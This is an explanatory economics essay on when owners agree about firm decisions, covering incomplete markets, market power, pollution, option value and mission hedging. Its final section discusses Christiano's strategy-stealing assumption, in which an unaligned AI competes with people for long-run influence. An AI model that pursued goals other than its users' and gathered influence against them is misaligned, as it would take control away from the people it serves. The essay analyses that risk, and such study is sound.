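The repair shop from the earlier examples pays 60 in a boom and 90 in a slump. Boom money costs 0.5 today and slump money 0.3, so the shop is worth 57. Suppose that some booms bring a flood, and that no traded security pays differently in a dry boom and a flooded one. The two kinds of boom money still cost 0.5 together, but market prices don't determine how much of that is for each. Instead of buying a second workbench, the manager could spend the same amount on pumps to hire out. The shop would then earn 10 less in a dry boom and 15 more in a flooded one.

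The shop has two owners. One lives on a hill and has a shadow price of 0.4 for dry-boom money and 0.1 for flood money. The other lives by the river and has a shadow price of 0.25 for each. They agree that the shop is worth 57 without pumps, but they value the change differently:

$$\text{hill: } -10(0.4) + 15(0.1) = -2.5 \qquad \text{river: } -10(0.25) + 15(0.25) = 1.25.$$

These figures are for the whole shop, so each owner's gain or loss is their share of them.

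Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, showed that such quarrels can't occur over a decision that doesn't change the set of returns available in the economy. If one shareholder favours it, they all do. This is the spanning condition again, except that the firm's own shares now count among the traded securities. The pumps don't meet the condition because they offer a new way to hold flood money. If a flood-insurance contract already traded at 0.15 for each unit it paid, dry-boom money would cost 0.35 and the pumps would lower the shop's value by 1.25. Both owners would reject them, because the riverside owner could get flood money more cheaply from the insurer. To decide, the manager would need to know the price of insurance but nothing about the owners.

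Ekern and Wilson also found agreement among shareholders who care only about the average and variance of their returns. In *Shareholder Unanimity* (2025), a survey of fifty years of this research, Zierhut and Hara report that this result doesn't require complete markets. It does require a riskless bond and securities that reproduce the owners' other income. The riverside owner has no security that reproduces the cost of a flooded house.

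Jacques Drèze proposed a rule in 1974 for cases where spanning fails. The manager averages the owners' valuations, weighting each by the share that person holds after trading. Suppose the hill owner ends up with 20 per cent of the shop and the riverside owner with 80 per cent. The pumps are then worth 0.2 × (−2.5) + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.5, so the manager should buy them. The riverside owner gains 1 and the hill owner loses 0.5, so a payment of 0.75 from the riverside owner to the hill owner would leave both better off. Drèze's rule requires only that this payment be possible, so the hill owner still loses 0.5 if nobody makes it.

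Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used the original owners' shares instead in 1979, since those owners pay for the investment. If the hill owner started with 60 per cent, the pumps are worth −1 and the manager should not buy them. Grossman and Hart assumed that each owner uses their own shadow prices to predict how an investment will affect the share price. The hill owner therefore expects the pumps to lower the price, even though the person buying the shares lives by the river. Zierhut and Hara cite a 2012 example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which, because of such mistakes, all the original owners could have gained by departing from the Grossman–Hart rule and compensating one another.

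Both rules are much harder to apply than present value. The manager has to know each owner's shadow prices, and owners who know how the manager will use the prices they report have a reason to exaggerate.

### Agreement before the shares change hands

Zierhut and Hara point out that Ekern and Wilson's result guarantees agreement only once trading is over. Before then, a new plan can change the prices at which owners trade, and owners who plan to sell shares want a high share price while those who plan to buy more want a low one. A higher market value doesn't necessarily suit every owner, because the things they want to buy may become more expensive too. Many economists in the 1970s thought it must, because it gives owners more to spend.

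Harry DeAngelo combined the two requirements in his 1981 synthesis of this literature. Securities other than the firm's own shares must reproduce the payoffs of every plan the firm could choose, and the firm's choice must not change prices. The firm's own shares no longer count because a change of plan also changes what they pay. If both requirements hold, each original owner wants the plan with the highest market value, even before trading starts.

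| Approach | What has to hold | What the manager must know about the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Ekern and Wilson | Traded securities, including the firm's shares, reproduce every plan | Nothing, if trading is over |
| Drèze | Owners can value payoffs that have no market price | Final owners' shares and shadow prices |
| Grossman and Hart | Original owners correctly predict how the share price will respond | Original owners' shares and shadow prices |
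| DeAngelo | Other securities reproduce every plan, and the firm can't move prices | Nothing |

Hart (1979) showed in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* that if each firm is negligible relative to the economy, its shareholders will want it to maximise market value even when markets are incomplete. But they may disagree about how to do it. Both owners of the repair shop could want the highest share price and still disagree about whether pumps would raise it, because there is no market price for money that is paid only if there is a flood.

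Partners can sometimes solve the problem by sharing risk. Smith extends his method for private risks to partnerships by combining the partners' attitudes and beliefs, as Robert Wilson had done in 1968. With the exponential utility that Smith assumes, partners who share beliefs and divide the risk efficiently act like one investor whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. In the earlier example, a farmer with a tolerance of 5 should refuse to plant the new seed. Four such farmers who shared one field equally would have a combined tolerance of 20, so the project would be worth 9.7 to the group, or about 2.4 each, and all four should want to plant. Their proxy needs to know their total tolerance but not how patient each farmer is.

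### When the owner is also a customer

Even if every risk has a market price, owners can disagree when their firm is large enough to move prices. Suppose that a firm is the only maker of some product, which costs nothing to produce. If it sells q units, the price is

$$p = 10 - q.$$

Profit at output q is q(10 − q). It is highest at an output of 5, where the price is 5 and the profit is 25. Customers also benefit, since most of them would have paid more than the price. Their total gain, called consumer surplus, is q²/2, or 12.5 at an output of 5.

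An owner who receives a share s of the profit and a share k of the consumer surplus gets

$$s\,q(10-q) + k\,\frac{q^2}{2}.$$

If k is no larger than s, this is highest when q = 10/(2 − k/s).

| Owner | Preferred output | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Takes profit and buys nothing (k = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Share of customers' gains is half their share of profit | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Share of customers' gains equals their share of profit | 10 | 0 |

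The owner in the last row wants the firm to give the product away. This person gets back whatever they pay for it as a dividend, so a high price has no lasting effect except to make them buy less than they would like. Azar and Vives (2018) conclude that the Fisher separation theorem doesn't apply under imperfect competition and that a firm with power over prices has no simple objective.

The manager can still limit the owners' losses by choosing an output of 6.7. The owner who buys nothing and the owner with equal shares of profit and customers' gains would then each get 11 per cent less than under their own best plan. Small moves away from the most profitable price reduce profit very little. Cutting the price from 5 to 4.5 lowers profit by only 0.25, while customers gain about 2.6. *What Do Shareholders Want?* uses the same reasoning to estimate how much owners' concern for customers should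 change prices. If owners value $10 of benefit to consumers as much as $1 of profit, the firm's markup, as a percentage of its price, should be about 10 per cent lower than the most profitable one.

In practice, few shareholders buy as large a fraction of a company's output as they own of its stock. Gans, Leigh and colleagues (2019) point out that monopoly prices will increase inequality if richer families own most of the shares while poorer ones do much of the buying. Kelsey and Milne (2006) find in *Imperfect Competition and Corporate Governance* that a monopoly distorts its market less when its decision-makers are also consumers.

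Owners can have other stakes in a firm's prices. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, observe that a General Motors shareholder who works there may want wages above the level that maximizes profit. They also note that investors with diversified portfolios care about the combined value of many firms. If two firms competed for the customers in the example, each choosing its output in response to the other's, each would produce 3.3. Someone who owned half of each firm would prefer that they produce 5 in total, because that would raise their joint profit from 22.2 to 25. So a proxy may need to know what else the owner holds and where the owner works and shops.

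A firm's size in the national economy is a poor guide to whether it can move prices. Azar and Vives note that neither General Motors nor Walmart has ever employed more than 1 per cent of American workers, though either may be a major employer in a particular town. Many small proxies following the same rule can also together move a price that none could move alone. This difficulty is related to the later experiments on AI agents that share resources.

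### What should the manager count profit in?

Power over prices also makes "maximum profit" ambiguous. Suppose that the only other good is bread, and that the price in the example is in loaves. At an output of 5, the firm earns 25 loaves, the most it can. But the owners may want to spend their profit on baskets that each contain one loaf and one unit of the firm's product. A basket costs 11 − q loaves, so the profit buys

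$$\frac{q(10-q)}{11-q}$$

baskets. This is highest at an output of about 7.7, which yields 5.4 baskets, compared with 4.2 at an output of 5. Higher output reduces the profit in loaves but makes the baskets cheaper.

A price-taker doesn't have this problem. If the price of a basket is fixed, the plan that earns the most loaves also buys the most baskets. Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jean-Philippe Vial drew attention to the problem in 1972 with a model of large competing firms. In *The price normalization problem in imperfect competition* (1999), Grodal and Dierker explain that changing the unit of account changes the firm's objective, and argue that no firm should base its objective on a unit chosen without an economic reason. Using dollars doesn't solve the problem, because what a dollar buys depends partly on the firm's own price. But the effect is small if owners spend little on the product.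 If each basket held a hundred loaves for every unit of the product, the best output would be about 5.1.

In *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*, Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000) say that maximising profit measured in other goods is justified only if shareholders neither own nor consume the firm's product. They propose maximising shareholders' real wealth instead. The manager checks whether a different price would let the owners as a group afford everything they buy at the current price, with something left over. If it would, the current price does not maximise their real wealth.

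Suppose that the owners are the firm's only customers and the price is 5. They buy 5 units and receive a profit of 25. If the price falls to 4, the profit falls by 1, but the same 5 units now cost 5 less. The group can afford its old purchases and has 4 to spare. The manager should keep cutting the price until the next small cut would cost as much in profit as it saved on the owners' purchases. In this example, that happens when

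$$10 - 2p = D,$$

where D is the amount the owners buy. If they buy nothing, the best price is 5. If they buy everything, D is 10 − p and the best price is 0. These are the outputs of 5 and 10 from before, but the manager can now find them from sales records, without learning any individual owner's preferences.

Dierker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the owners' combined gains, if a price maximises the owners' real wealth, no other price would let the group redistribute its purchases so that everyone was better off. They also give an example where those conditions fail and every price that maximises real wealth can be improved on. Even when maximising real wealth works for the group, an owner with many shares who never buys the product will lose from a price cut.

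### When a plan harms other people

Owners may also care about people who neither own the firm nor buy from it. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, so that shareholders can support good causes themselves. Kevin O'Leary's argument about charity is a special case of this. Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's argument for donations but not for harm a company causes by doing business.

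In their example, a company can make a profit of 100 without polluting or a profit of 150 while causing damage of 60. The damage falls on strangers. An owner gives it a weight of λ, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means treating it as seriously as an equal loss of profit. Small shareholders count only their share of the damage, just as they receive only their share of the profit, so the size of a stake doesn't affect the choice. An owner votes for the clean plan if

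$$100 > 150 - 60\lambda,$$

which requires λ to be above 5/6.

Owners can pollute first and repair the damage later without ending up worse off only if repair costs no more than avoiding the damage would have. The dirty plan earns 150 and the clean plan earns 100. If the owners can undo all the damage for 40, the dirty plan is best for everyone, because those who care can pay for the repair and still have 110 left. If repair costs 80, they would have only 70 left and would have done better with the clean plan. Each owner also has to be able to pay for a share of the repair in proportion to their stake.

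Hart and Zingales doubt that this is often possible. They ask whether shareholders could always pay to reverse an oil-drilling project. They also consider Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which people have used in mass shootings. Shareholders who care about such killings might achieve less by spending their dividends on gun control than by getting Walmart to stop selling the magazines. Corporate donations are different, since nobody with a λ below 1 would vote for the company to give away 60 to do 60 worth of good.

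The manager can't tell from the share price which plan the owners want. In Hart and Zingales's model, people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. They will pay the full 150 for a company that has already chosen to pollute, but might vote against polluting if asked. As indirect support for this view, Hart and Zingales cite a study in which 10 to 25 per cent of households didn't answer the door after being warned that the visitor might be a fundraiser.

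This makes clean companies vulnerable to takeovers. Suppose a bidder offers 120 for the company worth 100, plans to make it pollute, and announces that if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused to sell will get only 110. A small shareholder who can't affect the result does better to sell whether or not the bid succeeds, even if most shareholders would have voted against it. Nobody would profit from paying 150 for a polluting company and making it clean, because it would then be worth only 100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They say it is weaker than it used to be, because American law now discourages such two-price offers and many companies have defences that in effect force a vote.

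Hart and Zingales suggest asking the owners, through cheap online polls or funds that promise to vote in a particular way on certain issues. The manager doesn't need to know anyone's exact λ, only whether most owners would give up 50 of profit to prevent 60 of damage. But even if the owners vote for restraint, it may do no good, because a rival with lower costs could take the company's customers and cause the damage instead.

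### The case for market value

Market value is easier to check than welfare. If a board wastes money, its share price will usually fall, but a board can justify almost anything by claiming to serve its owners' values. Hart and Zingales call shareholder welfare "a very slippery concept to define and measure" and acknowledge that managers could use ethical language to cover self-interest. Managers can also use profit as an excuse. Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold as chief executive of the drug company Turing, said he had a legal duty to shareholders to maximise their return, though Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law.

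Votes can also fail to produce a clear answer. Suppose three equal owners are choosing between a cheap plan, a clean plan and a plan that saves jobs. The first owner ranks them in that order. The second prefers clean, then jobs, then cheap, and the third prefers jobs, then cheap, then clean. Two of the three prefer cheap to clean, two prefer clean to jobs, and two prefer jobs to cheap, so each plan loses to another. Hart and Zingales concede that market value might be the best workable goal if owners' social preferences differ enough, though they want evidence before accepting this.

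But market value can be an imprecise goal. Zierhut and Hara stress that profit has no definite meaning for a plan whose payoffs the market can't price. Anyone can look up the price of the repair shop's shares today, but not what it would be if the shop had bought pumps. An outsider can therefore catch a manager who steals, but can't always show that a manager rejected a better plan.

Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, point to a sharp rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues. Some of these press for changes that may lower market value, which is hard to explain if shareholders want only money. Hellwig (2026), in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, questions whether maximising market value serves even owners who want only money. In this model, early owners invest in a firm and then either sell it or shut it down, while later owners hire the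 workers and collect the profits. Decisions that suit each group in turn also maximise their combined gains if share prices always equal the firm's true value, but the groups' interests generally conflict if prices stray from it.

Hellwig then considers a market that overreacts to news. Early owners invest too much, because they can sell at an inflated price after good news and close the firm after bad news. They also close some firms worth keeping, because buyers have become too pessimistic to pay for them. Everyone in the model is rational and honest. Giving early owners more control over a firm's later strategy can raise its share price, but if every firm does this, the whole economy can be worse off.

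This undermines Rau's advice about pensioners and graduates, which relies on accurate share prices. If the market undervalues a fifty-year project, a pensioner who has to sell this year may be better off without it, while a graduate who can wait should want it. A proxy who suspects the market is wrong therefore needs to know when the owner plans to sell.

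## Does the owner know yet what they want?

Most of the owners discussed so far could have told a proxy what they wanted if asked. But a trustee investing an inheritance for an 18-year-old may get no useful answer, because the beneficiary doesn't yet know whether they will want to open a restaurant or train as a doctor.

If the trustee can foresee the price of everything the beneficiary might want, it makes no difference whether the beneficiary knows yet what they want. The two-step proof works for each possible taste, since a future doctor and a future restaurateur can both buy more with 164 than with 155. The trustee can choose investments by present value and leave decisions about how to use the proceeds until later. Problems arise when it is costly to turn the proceeds into whatever the beneficiary ends up wanting.

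### How cheap does later trade have to be?

Suppose Plan X yields 120 units of good A, while Plan Y yields 50 units of A and 50 of good B. The beneficiary will eventually want only one of the two. They can exchange A and B one for one, but lose a fraction k of whatever they trade.

| | If the beneficiary wants A | If the beneficiary wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 120 | 120(1 − k) |
| Plan Y | 100 − 50k | 100 − 50k |

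Someone who wants A is always better off with X. Someone who wants B is better off with X if

$$120(1-k) > 100 - 50k, \quad\text{so}\quad k < \tfrac{2}{7}.$$

The trustee can therefore choose X without knowing the beneficiary's taste, as long as trading loses less than about 29 per cent of the amount traded. If trading lost nothing, X would be worth 20 more than Y. But a beneficiary who wants B has to trade 120 units under X and only 50 under Y, so X is better for them only if trading the extra 70 units loses less than 20.

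The same division shows how good a market has to be for other versions of X.

| Units of A from Plan X | Lead over Plan Y with free trade | Largest loss in trade at which X is still best for both tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2% |
| 105 | 5 | 9% |
| 120 | 20 | 29% |
| 150 | 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 67% |

A trustee needs an almost frictionless market to justify pursuing the last 1 per cent of present value, but can tolerate a very bad market when one plan is worth twice as much as the alternative.

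When k is below 2/7, X is also best for a beneficiary who wants some of each good. If k is 0.2, for example, they can trade 62.5 of A for 50 of B and keep 57.5 of A, which is more A than Y would have given them.

The market also has to be open when the beneficiary makes up their mind. Suppose trade costs only 10 per cent, but there is a one-in-four chance that it will be impossible by then. The average loss is then 32.5 per cent, and someone who wants B gets an average of 83.75 units from Y, compared with 81 from X.

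If k is above 2/7, the trustee has to consider how likely each taste is. With no trade, X gives the beneficiary either 120 units of what they want or none, while Y always gives them 50. X is better on average if the chance of wanting B is below 58 per cent. If trade is possible but destroys half of what is traded, that limit rises to 75 per cent. The limits are lower for a cautious beneficiary. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, the 75 per cent limit falls to 68 per cent, and with no trade any chance of wanting B rules out X.

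These averages treat a unit of B for someone who wants B as worth the same as a unit of A for someone who wants A. If B is a medicine and A is wine, the trustee should give more weight to the possibility that the owner will need B.

### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later, like diners who book a restaurant before they know what they will feel like eating. Someone who already knows what they want can judge each menu by its best dish. Combining two menus then gives them nothing better than the better of the two. Kreps allowed for people who prefer the combined menu to either one alone, and proved that if their choices meet certain consistency conditions, they act as though they were uncertain about their own future tastes. They value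 a menu M at

$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x).$$

Each s is a taste the person might turn out to have. The term u_s(x) combines how likely that taste is with how much the person would then value option x.

Suppose a third plan, Z, yields 120 units of B, the goods can't be exchanged, and each taste is equally likely. A trustee who commits to X or to Z gives the beneficiary an average of 60 useful units. If the trustee can keep both plans available until the beneficiary decides, the average is 120, so being able to choose later adds 60 units, as much as committing to either plan provides.

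Kreps assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. With frictionless markets, this is enough to justify choosing by present value, because a richer owner can buy everything a poorer one can and more. Below the 2/7 limit, the beneficiary can likewise get anything from X that they could have got from Y. Above it, each plan offers something the other doesn't.

In the original theory, a trustee can't work out a person's possible tastes just by watching which menus they prefer, because different lists of tastes can explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) used a richer set of choices and showed that essentially only one list then fits. The trustee still can't distinguish a strong but unlikely taste from a mild but likely one, since the formula above depends only on likelihood and strength combined,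 but choosing between menus doesn't require that distinction.

Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu of options, like the owner mentioned earlier who would gamble away any cash within reach.

### Choices that can't be undone

Arrow and Anthony Fisher (not Irving) applied similar reasoning to nature conservation in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), a landowner can develop a tract now or wait until the future benefits become clearer. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but development can't be undone.

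Suppose the trustee owns a wood and could replace it with holiday cottages. Building now brings in 10 this year, while leaving the wood alone brings in nothing. From next year, the cottages will be worth 60. The wood will be worth 90 if the beneficiary turns out to love it and 20 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

On average, the wood will be worth 55, so a trustee who looks only at averages would build now and expect a total of 70. But waiting lets the beneficiary keep the wood if they love it and build if they don't. That is worth 75 on average, 5 more than building now.

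The trustee who relied on averages underestimated the value of waiting by 15. Writing D for the future value of development and P for that of preservation, this difference is

$$E[\max(D,P)] - \max(E[D],E[P]) = 75 - 60 = 15.$$

Economists call it quasi-option value. Anthony Fisher shows that it is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. He also admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, ignored it by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

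The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Besides uncertainty and irreversibility, it requires that the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime. If the beneficiary will know no more next year than they do now, waiting costs the trustee 10 with no benefit.

Anthony Fisher argued that this is the same quantity as the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had calculated for business investments. A reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof. Dixit and Pindyck's figure also includes any gain from waiting that would exist even without uncertainty. A factory may be worth delaying because the price of its product is rising, whatever its owner later learns about their own tastes.

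As with the family home, losing the wood matters less if the beneficiary could buy a similar one nearby. Waiting can also close off options. A beneficiary who puts off studying science until they are sure they want to be a doctor may start too late.

Uncertain tastes can also affect the discount rate. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) considers how much of an environmental asset to conserve when nobody knows what people will want in future. Under certain conditions, allowing for this uncertainty has the same effect as discounting future benefits at a lower rate, so a trustee who used the market rate would undervalue the wood.

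### When the price of the thing wanted is uncertain

Even an owner who knows what they will want may not know what it will cost. Suppose someone will need care in old age, and a unit of care is equally likely to cost 1 or 2. One plan pays 100 in either case. Another pays 70 if care costs 1 and 120 if it costs 2.

The steady plan buys 100 units of care or 50, and the variable plan buys 70 or 60. An owner who needs at least 60 units should take the variable plan. An owner who finds every extra unit equally useful should take the steady plan, which buys an average of 75 units instead of 65.

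A market in which the owner could trade money between the two outcomes would remove the disagreement. Suppose a promise to pay 1 if care is cheap cost 0.4 today, and so did a promise to pay 1 if care is expensive. The steady plan would then be worth 80 and the variable plan 76. An owner who needs 60 units of care could take the steady plan and give up 20 of the money they would receive if care is cheap, in exchange for 20 more if it is expensive. They could then buy 80 units if care is cheap and 60 if it is expensive, which is better than the variable plan. Without such a market, the proxy has to know how badly the owner needs care.

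An owner may also want more money in circumstances where their income would fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this to AI stocks. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's specification.) In its model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter. Dividends become 3.2 times as large for AI stocks but only 1.2 times as large for other stocks. If there is a 1 per cent chance of such a leap in each period, households value AI stocks at roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks. AI stocks protect households only partly, because households can't buy founders' private stakes. This protection is also worth less if the leap might cause human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the dividends.

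### Charities that invest in their opponents

Many charitable foundations tell their investment managers to seek the best return for the risk and leave other staff to spend the money on good causes. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, calls this the firewall approach. It resembles Fisher separation, with the charity's mission in place of the owner's tastes. University leaders have often defended their endowments on similar grounds. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) report that these leaders have largely resisted students' demands to divest from Israel by citing fiduciary duty, institutional neutrality or both.

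Roth Tran argues that some foundations should buy extra shares in companies they oppose instead of divesting, a strategy she calls mission hedging. If smoking increases, tobacco shares may rise, and an anti-smoking foundation that owns them will have more money when the money is most useful. If smoking declines, the foundation will have less money but also less need for it.

Suppose a foundation has 100 to invest for a year, and smoking is equally likely to rise or fall. An ordinary portfolio will be worth 105 in either case. Tobacco shares will be worth 130 if smoking rises and 80 if it falls, which is also 105 on average. Each unit of money the foundation spends on its campaign persuades two people to quit if smoking has risen, but only one if it has fallen. On average, 157.5 people quit if the foundation holds the ordinary portfolio, and 170 if it holds the tobacco shares.

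Holding tobacco shares helps an anti-smoking foundation only if its money achieves more when smoking is common. Roth Tran gives two reasons why a foundation's money might achieve more as a problem grows. An advertising campaign may persuade a fixed fraction of smokers, and so reach more people when there are more of them. Or each further bit of harm may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. If each person who quit cost the foundation the same whether smoking was common or rare, and each counted equally, tobacco shares would offer no advantage.

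*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* therefore uses the broader term "mission-correlated investing". A donor's contribution is the money they give multiplied by what each dollar achieves, so the average contribution rises if the two tend to be high together. Sometimes a dollar achieves most when the world is already doing well. For example, a charity that delivers vaccines may save many more lives once a good vaccine exists. If it owns shares in the vaccine's developer, it will have more money if the vaccine works and less if it fails. This makes good outcomes better and bad ones worse, which the paper calls mission leveraging.

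In both the tobacco-share and vaccine examples, the charity wants more money when results are cheap, but the owner who needs 60 units of care wants more money when care is expensive. A proxy who knows only that the price of what the owner wants will vary can't tell which way to hedge.

### How large is the gain?

Mission-correlated investing has roughly the same effect on expected results as an extra return of

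$$\rho \times \sigma_R \times \sigma_E,$$

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the investment's return, σ_E is that of the charity's effectiveness as a fraction of its average, and ρ is the correlation between them. In the tobacco example, these are 25 per cent, one-third and 1, so the extra return is 8.3 per cent. That example assumed a perfect correlation and large swings in effectiveness. With a correlation of 0.3, shares that vary by 30 per cent a year and effectiveness that varies by 12.5 per cent, the extra return is only 1.1 per cent.

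A correlation of 0.3 may even be too high. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was about 0.2, and it fell almost to zero after subtracting the movements of the whole market.

The foundation also takes more risk by concentrating its investments. Suppose the whole market varies by 15 per cent a year, and tobacco shares have the same average return and move with the market but also have extra swings of their own. If additional spending has the logarithmic diminishing returns used earlier, the added risk of putting the entire fund into tobacco is equivalent to losing 3.4 per cent a year, three times the benefit. A small stake works better because the benefit grows in proportion to the stake, while the loss from added risk grows with its square. The best stake is about a sixth of the fund, which gives a net gain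 of about 0.1 per cent a year.

Roth Tran doesn't estimate the gain and recommends judging each case separately. In 2022, donors informally estimated that AI stocks would benefit someone funding AI safety by about 1 per cent a year (range 0.4 to 3 per cent), before adjusting for the extra risk. Estimates of the net gain were well below 1 per cent, and diversifying a concentrated fund usually looked more valuable than adding a hedge.

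Diversifying can be a form of mission-correlated investing. If a cause's main donors all own the same risky asset and it collapses, good projects lose their funding and each remaining dollar achieves more. The donors who can then help most are those who invested in something else. If the asset makes up 30 per cent of the donors' combined wealth, informal estimates put the cost of owning the same asset as other donors at about 10 per cent a year. That figure is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 24 per cent.

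Buying tobacco shares might also help tobacco companies. Roth Tran thinks this is unlikely at the scale of most foundations, citing a model in which environmentally minded investors must account for at least 20 per cent of the investment in a polluting firm before their choices make it adopt cleaner technology. Donors may object too, although 64 per cent of American foundations received no donations in 2011. A foundation's employees may also put less effort into fighting tobacco if their salaries depend on tobacco profits.

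### What if the donor changes their mind?

Mission hedging requires the foundation to know its mission. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), Roth Tran called it "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and said she was not arguing against divestment in general. A university that supports education of every kind has no strong reason to hedge against climate change with oil shares, so it might still choose to divest. Even a foundation with two definite missions probably gains less from each hedge than a foundation with one, because it can move money to whichever mission needs it more.

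Some donors remain neutral between causes and plan to support whichever offers the best results when they give. Suppose such a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will still want to fund tobacco control next year. If they switch to malaria, the tobacco shares will have added risk without being any more likely to pay when malaria projects are most effective. This possibility halves the expected benefit of each share, so the best stake also halves, to about a twelfth of the fund. The net gain falls to a quarter of what it was, or about 0.02 per cent a year.

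The donor keeps some flexibility after buying tobacco shares, because they can sell them in minutes and spend the money on bed nets. They would have much less if they spent the fund on a tobacco research laboratory that nobody else wanted to buy. The more causes the donor might support, the less they gain from hedging. With ten equally likely causes, each with its own equally good hedge and unrelated risks, the best mix of all ten hedges would add only about 0.01 per cent a year, which would hardly pay for the work of finding them.

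## Can an AI proxy gather resources for people without knowing their goals?

An AI that works for people over decades may gather things that are much harder to sell than tobacco shares, such as scientific knowledge, political allies or control of a shipping route. It may also have to start long before those people know what they want. Whether it can still serve them well depends largely on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those people meant it to have) can do to influence the long-run future, a similar-sized group of people can do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later.

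The name comes from game theory, where stealing a strategy means using the one an opponent would have used. The people's AI can do this without spying on its rival, as long as it is equally good at finding strategies.

### The argument from symmetry

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups with 1 per cent each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, there are 100 players in identical positions. None of them should expect to do better than the rest, so people should end up with 99 per cent of the influence on average. Jessica Taylor made this argument in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which deals with games in which the players' shares always add up to one.

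The argument applies only to majorities. Suppose five players each choose one of ten colours, and those who choose the most popular colour split a prize equally. If three players agree on a colour picked at random, they are certain to win. Each of the other two has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the colour, and would then get at most a quarter of the prize. The three therefore receive at least 95 per cent of the prize on average. The other two can't win the same way, because they are a minority even if they choose together.

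Christiano gives several reasons to think the real world is roughly symmetrical. Much influence comes from money and other resources, and an AI that works for people can make money exactly as its rival does but put it into a different account. Other strategies rely on helping those who share one's values, and a majority can copy these too, since its values are at least as common as its rival's. He also thinks present decisions hardly affect what the universe will eventually make possible. Those decisions might speed up or delay the settlement of space by decades, but stars change over far longer periods.

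Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption. In a parliament with obscure rules, for example, a manoeuvre might help one set of values and be useless for any other. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on. A poll attached to his post asked how likely the approximation was to be good enough, and the median answer from 23 readers was 28 per cent.

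### How the argument resembles Fisher's

Christiano argues from symmetry between players and doesn't cite Fisher. The comparison with the separation theorem is only an analogy, but most of the parts match.

| Separation theorem | Strategy-stealing assumption |
|---|---|
| Owners whose preferences the manager doesn't know | People who don't yet know what they want in the long run |
| Manager | AI that works for them |
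| Wealth | Flexible influence |
| Plan with the highest present value | Strategy that gains the most flexible influence |
| Owners borrow, lend and spend as they like | People decide later how to use their influence |
| Market prices | No equivalent |

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar division of work, in which everyone has an AI assistant that makes money and fights wars for them, then gives them the resources to enjoy as they like. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard don't have to be good at guarding, because the guard's work serves their values. Likewise, people could become useless as workers without their values losing influence. Carlsmith has doubts about this picture, partly because it treats an agent's goals and its skill at pursuing them as separable.

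The theorem identifies the best plan for an owner at given prices, whatever anyone else is doing, while the symmetry argument compares players with one another and so supports only a claim about their shares. If fighting among the players destroyed half of all resources, people could still hold 99 per cent of what was left.

The people who eventually decide how to use the resources may also not be the people the AI began working for. A sixteenth-century noble could gather land for his descendants but couldn't make them use it as he wished. Christiano thinks such changes between generations have been the most important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. He worries less about future changes because he is inclined to let later generations have their turn, as earlier ones did for him.

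### Can an AI copy a plan without the goal behind it?

In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how an AI could match a rival's planning without a final goal of its own. An AI built to fill the universe with paperclips can work backwards from that goal, but the people's AI has no final goal to start from. Christiano replied that the assumption amounts to the claim that good plans for a particular long-term goal can be turned into good plans for gaining flexible influence. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy that is useful for many long-term goals.

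Dai compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is getting into better positions, but you can't do the same unless you hand every decision to a program that plays to win. Dai also asked what would happen if people didn't see the value of something, such as a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano answered that if people expect their rivals' resources to be more useful than their own, an AI that serves them well will gather the same resources as their rivals. In his proposal, the AI's estimates of what is useful would reflect everything its rivals know.

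The separation theorem gives "useful for many goals" an exact meaning in one setting, a complete and frictionless market. Suppose an AI can acquire either a data centre that would sell for 120 or farmland that would sell for 100. In such a market, the data centre is more useful for every goal, including growing food. But if the choice is between a reputation for keeping promises and a two-year lead in robotics, neither has a market price, and which is more useful depends on whether people will want to settle disputes by treaty or build quickly.

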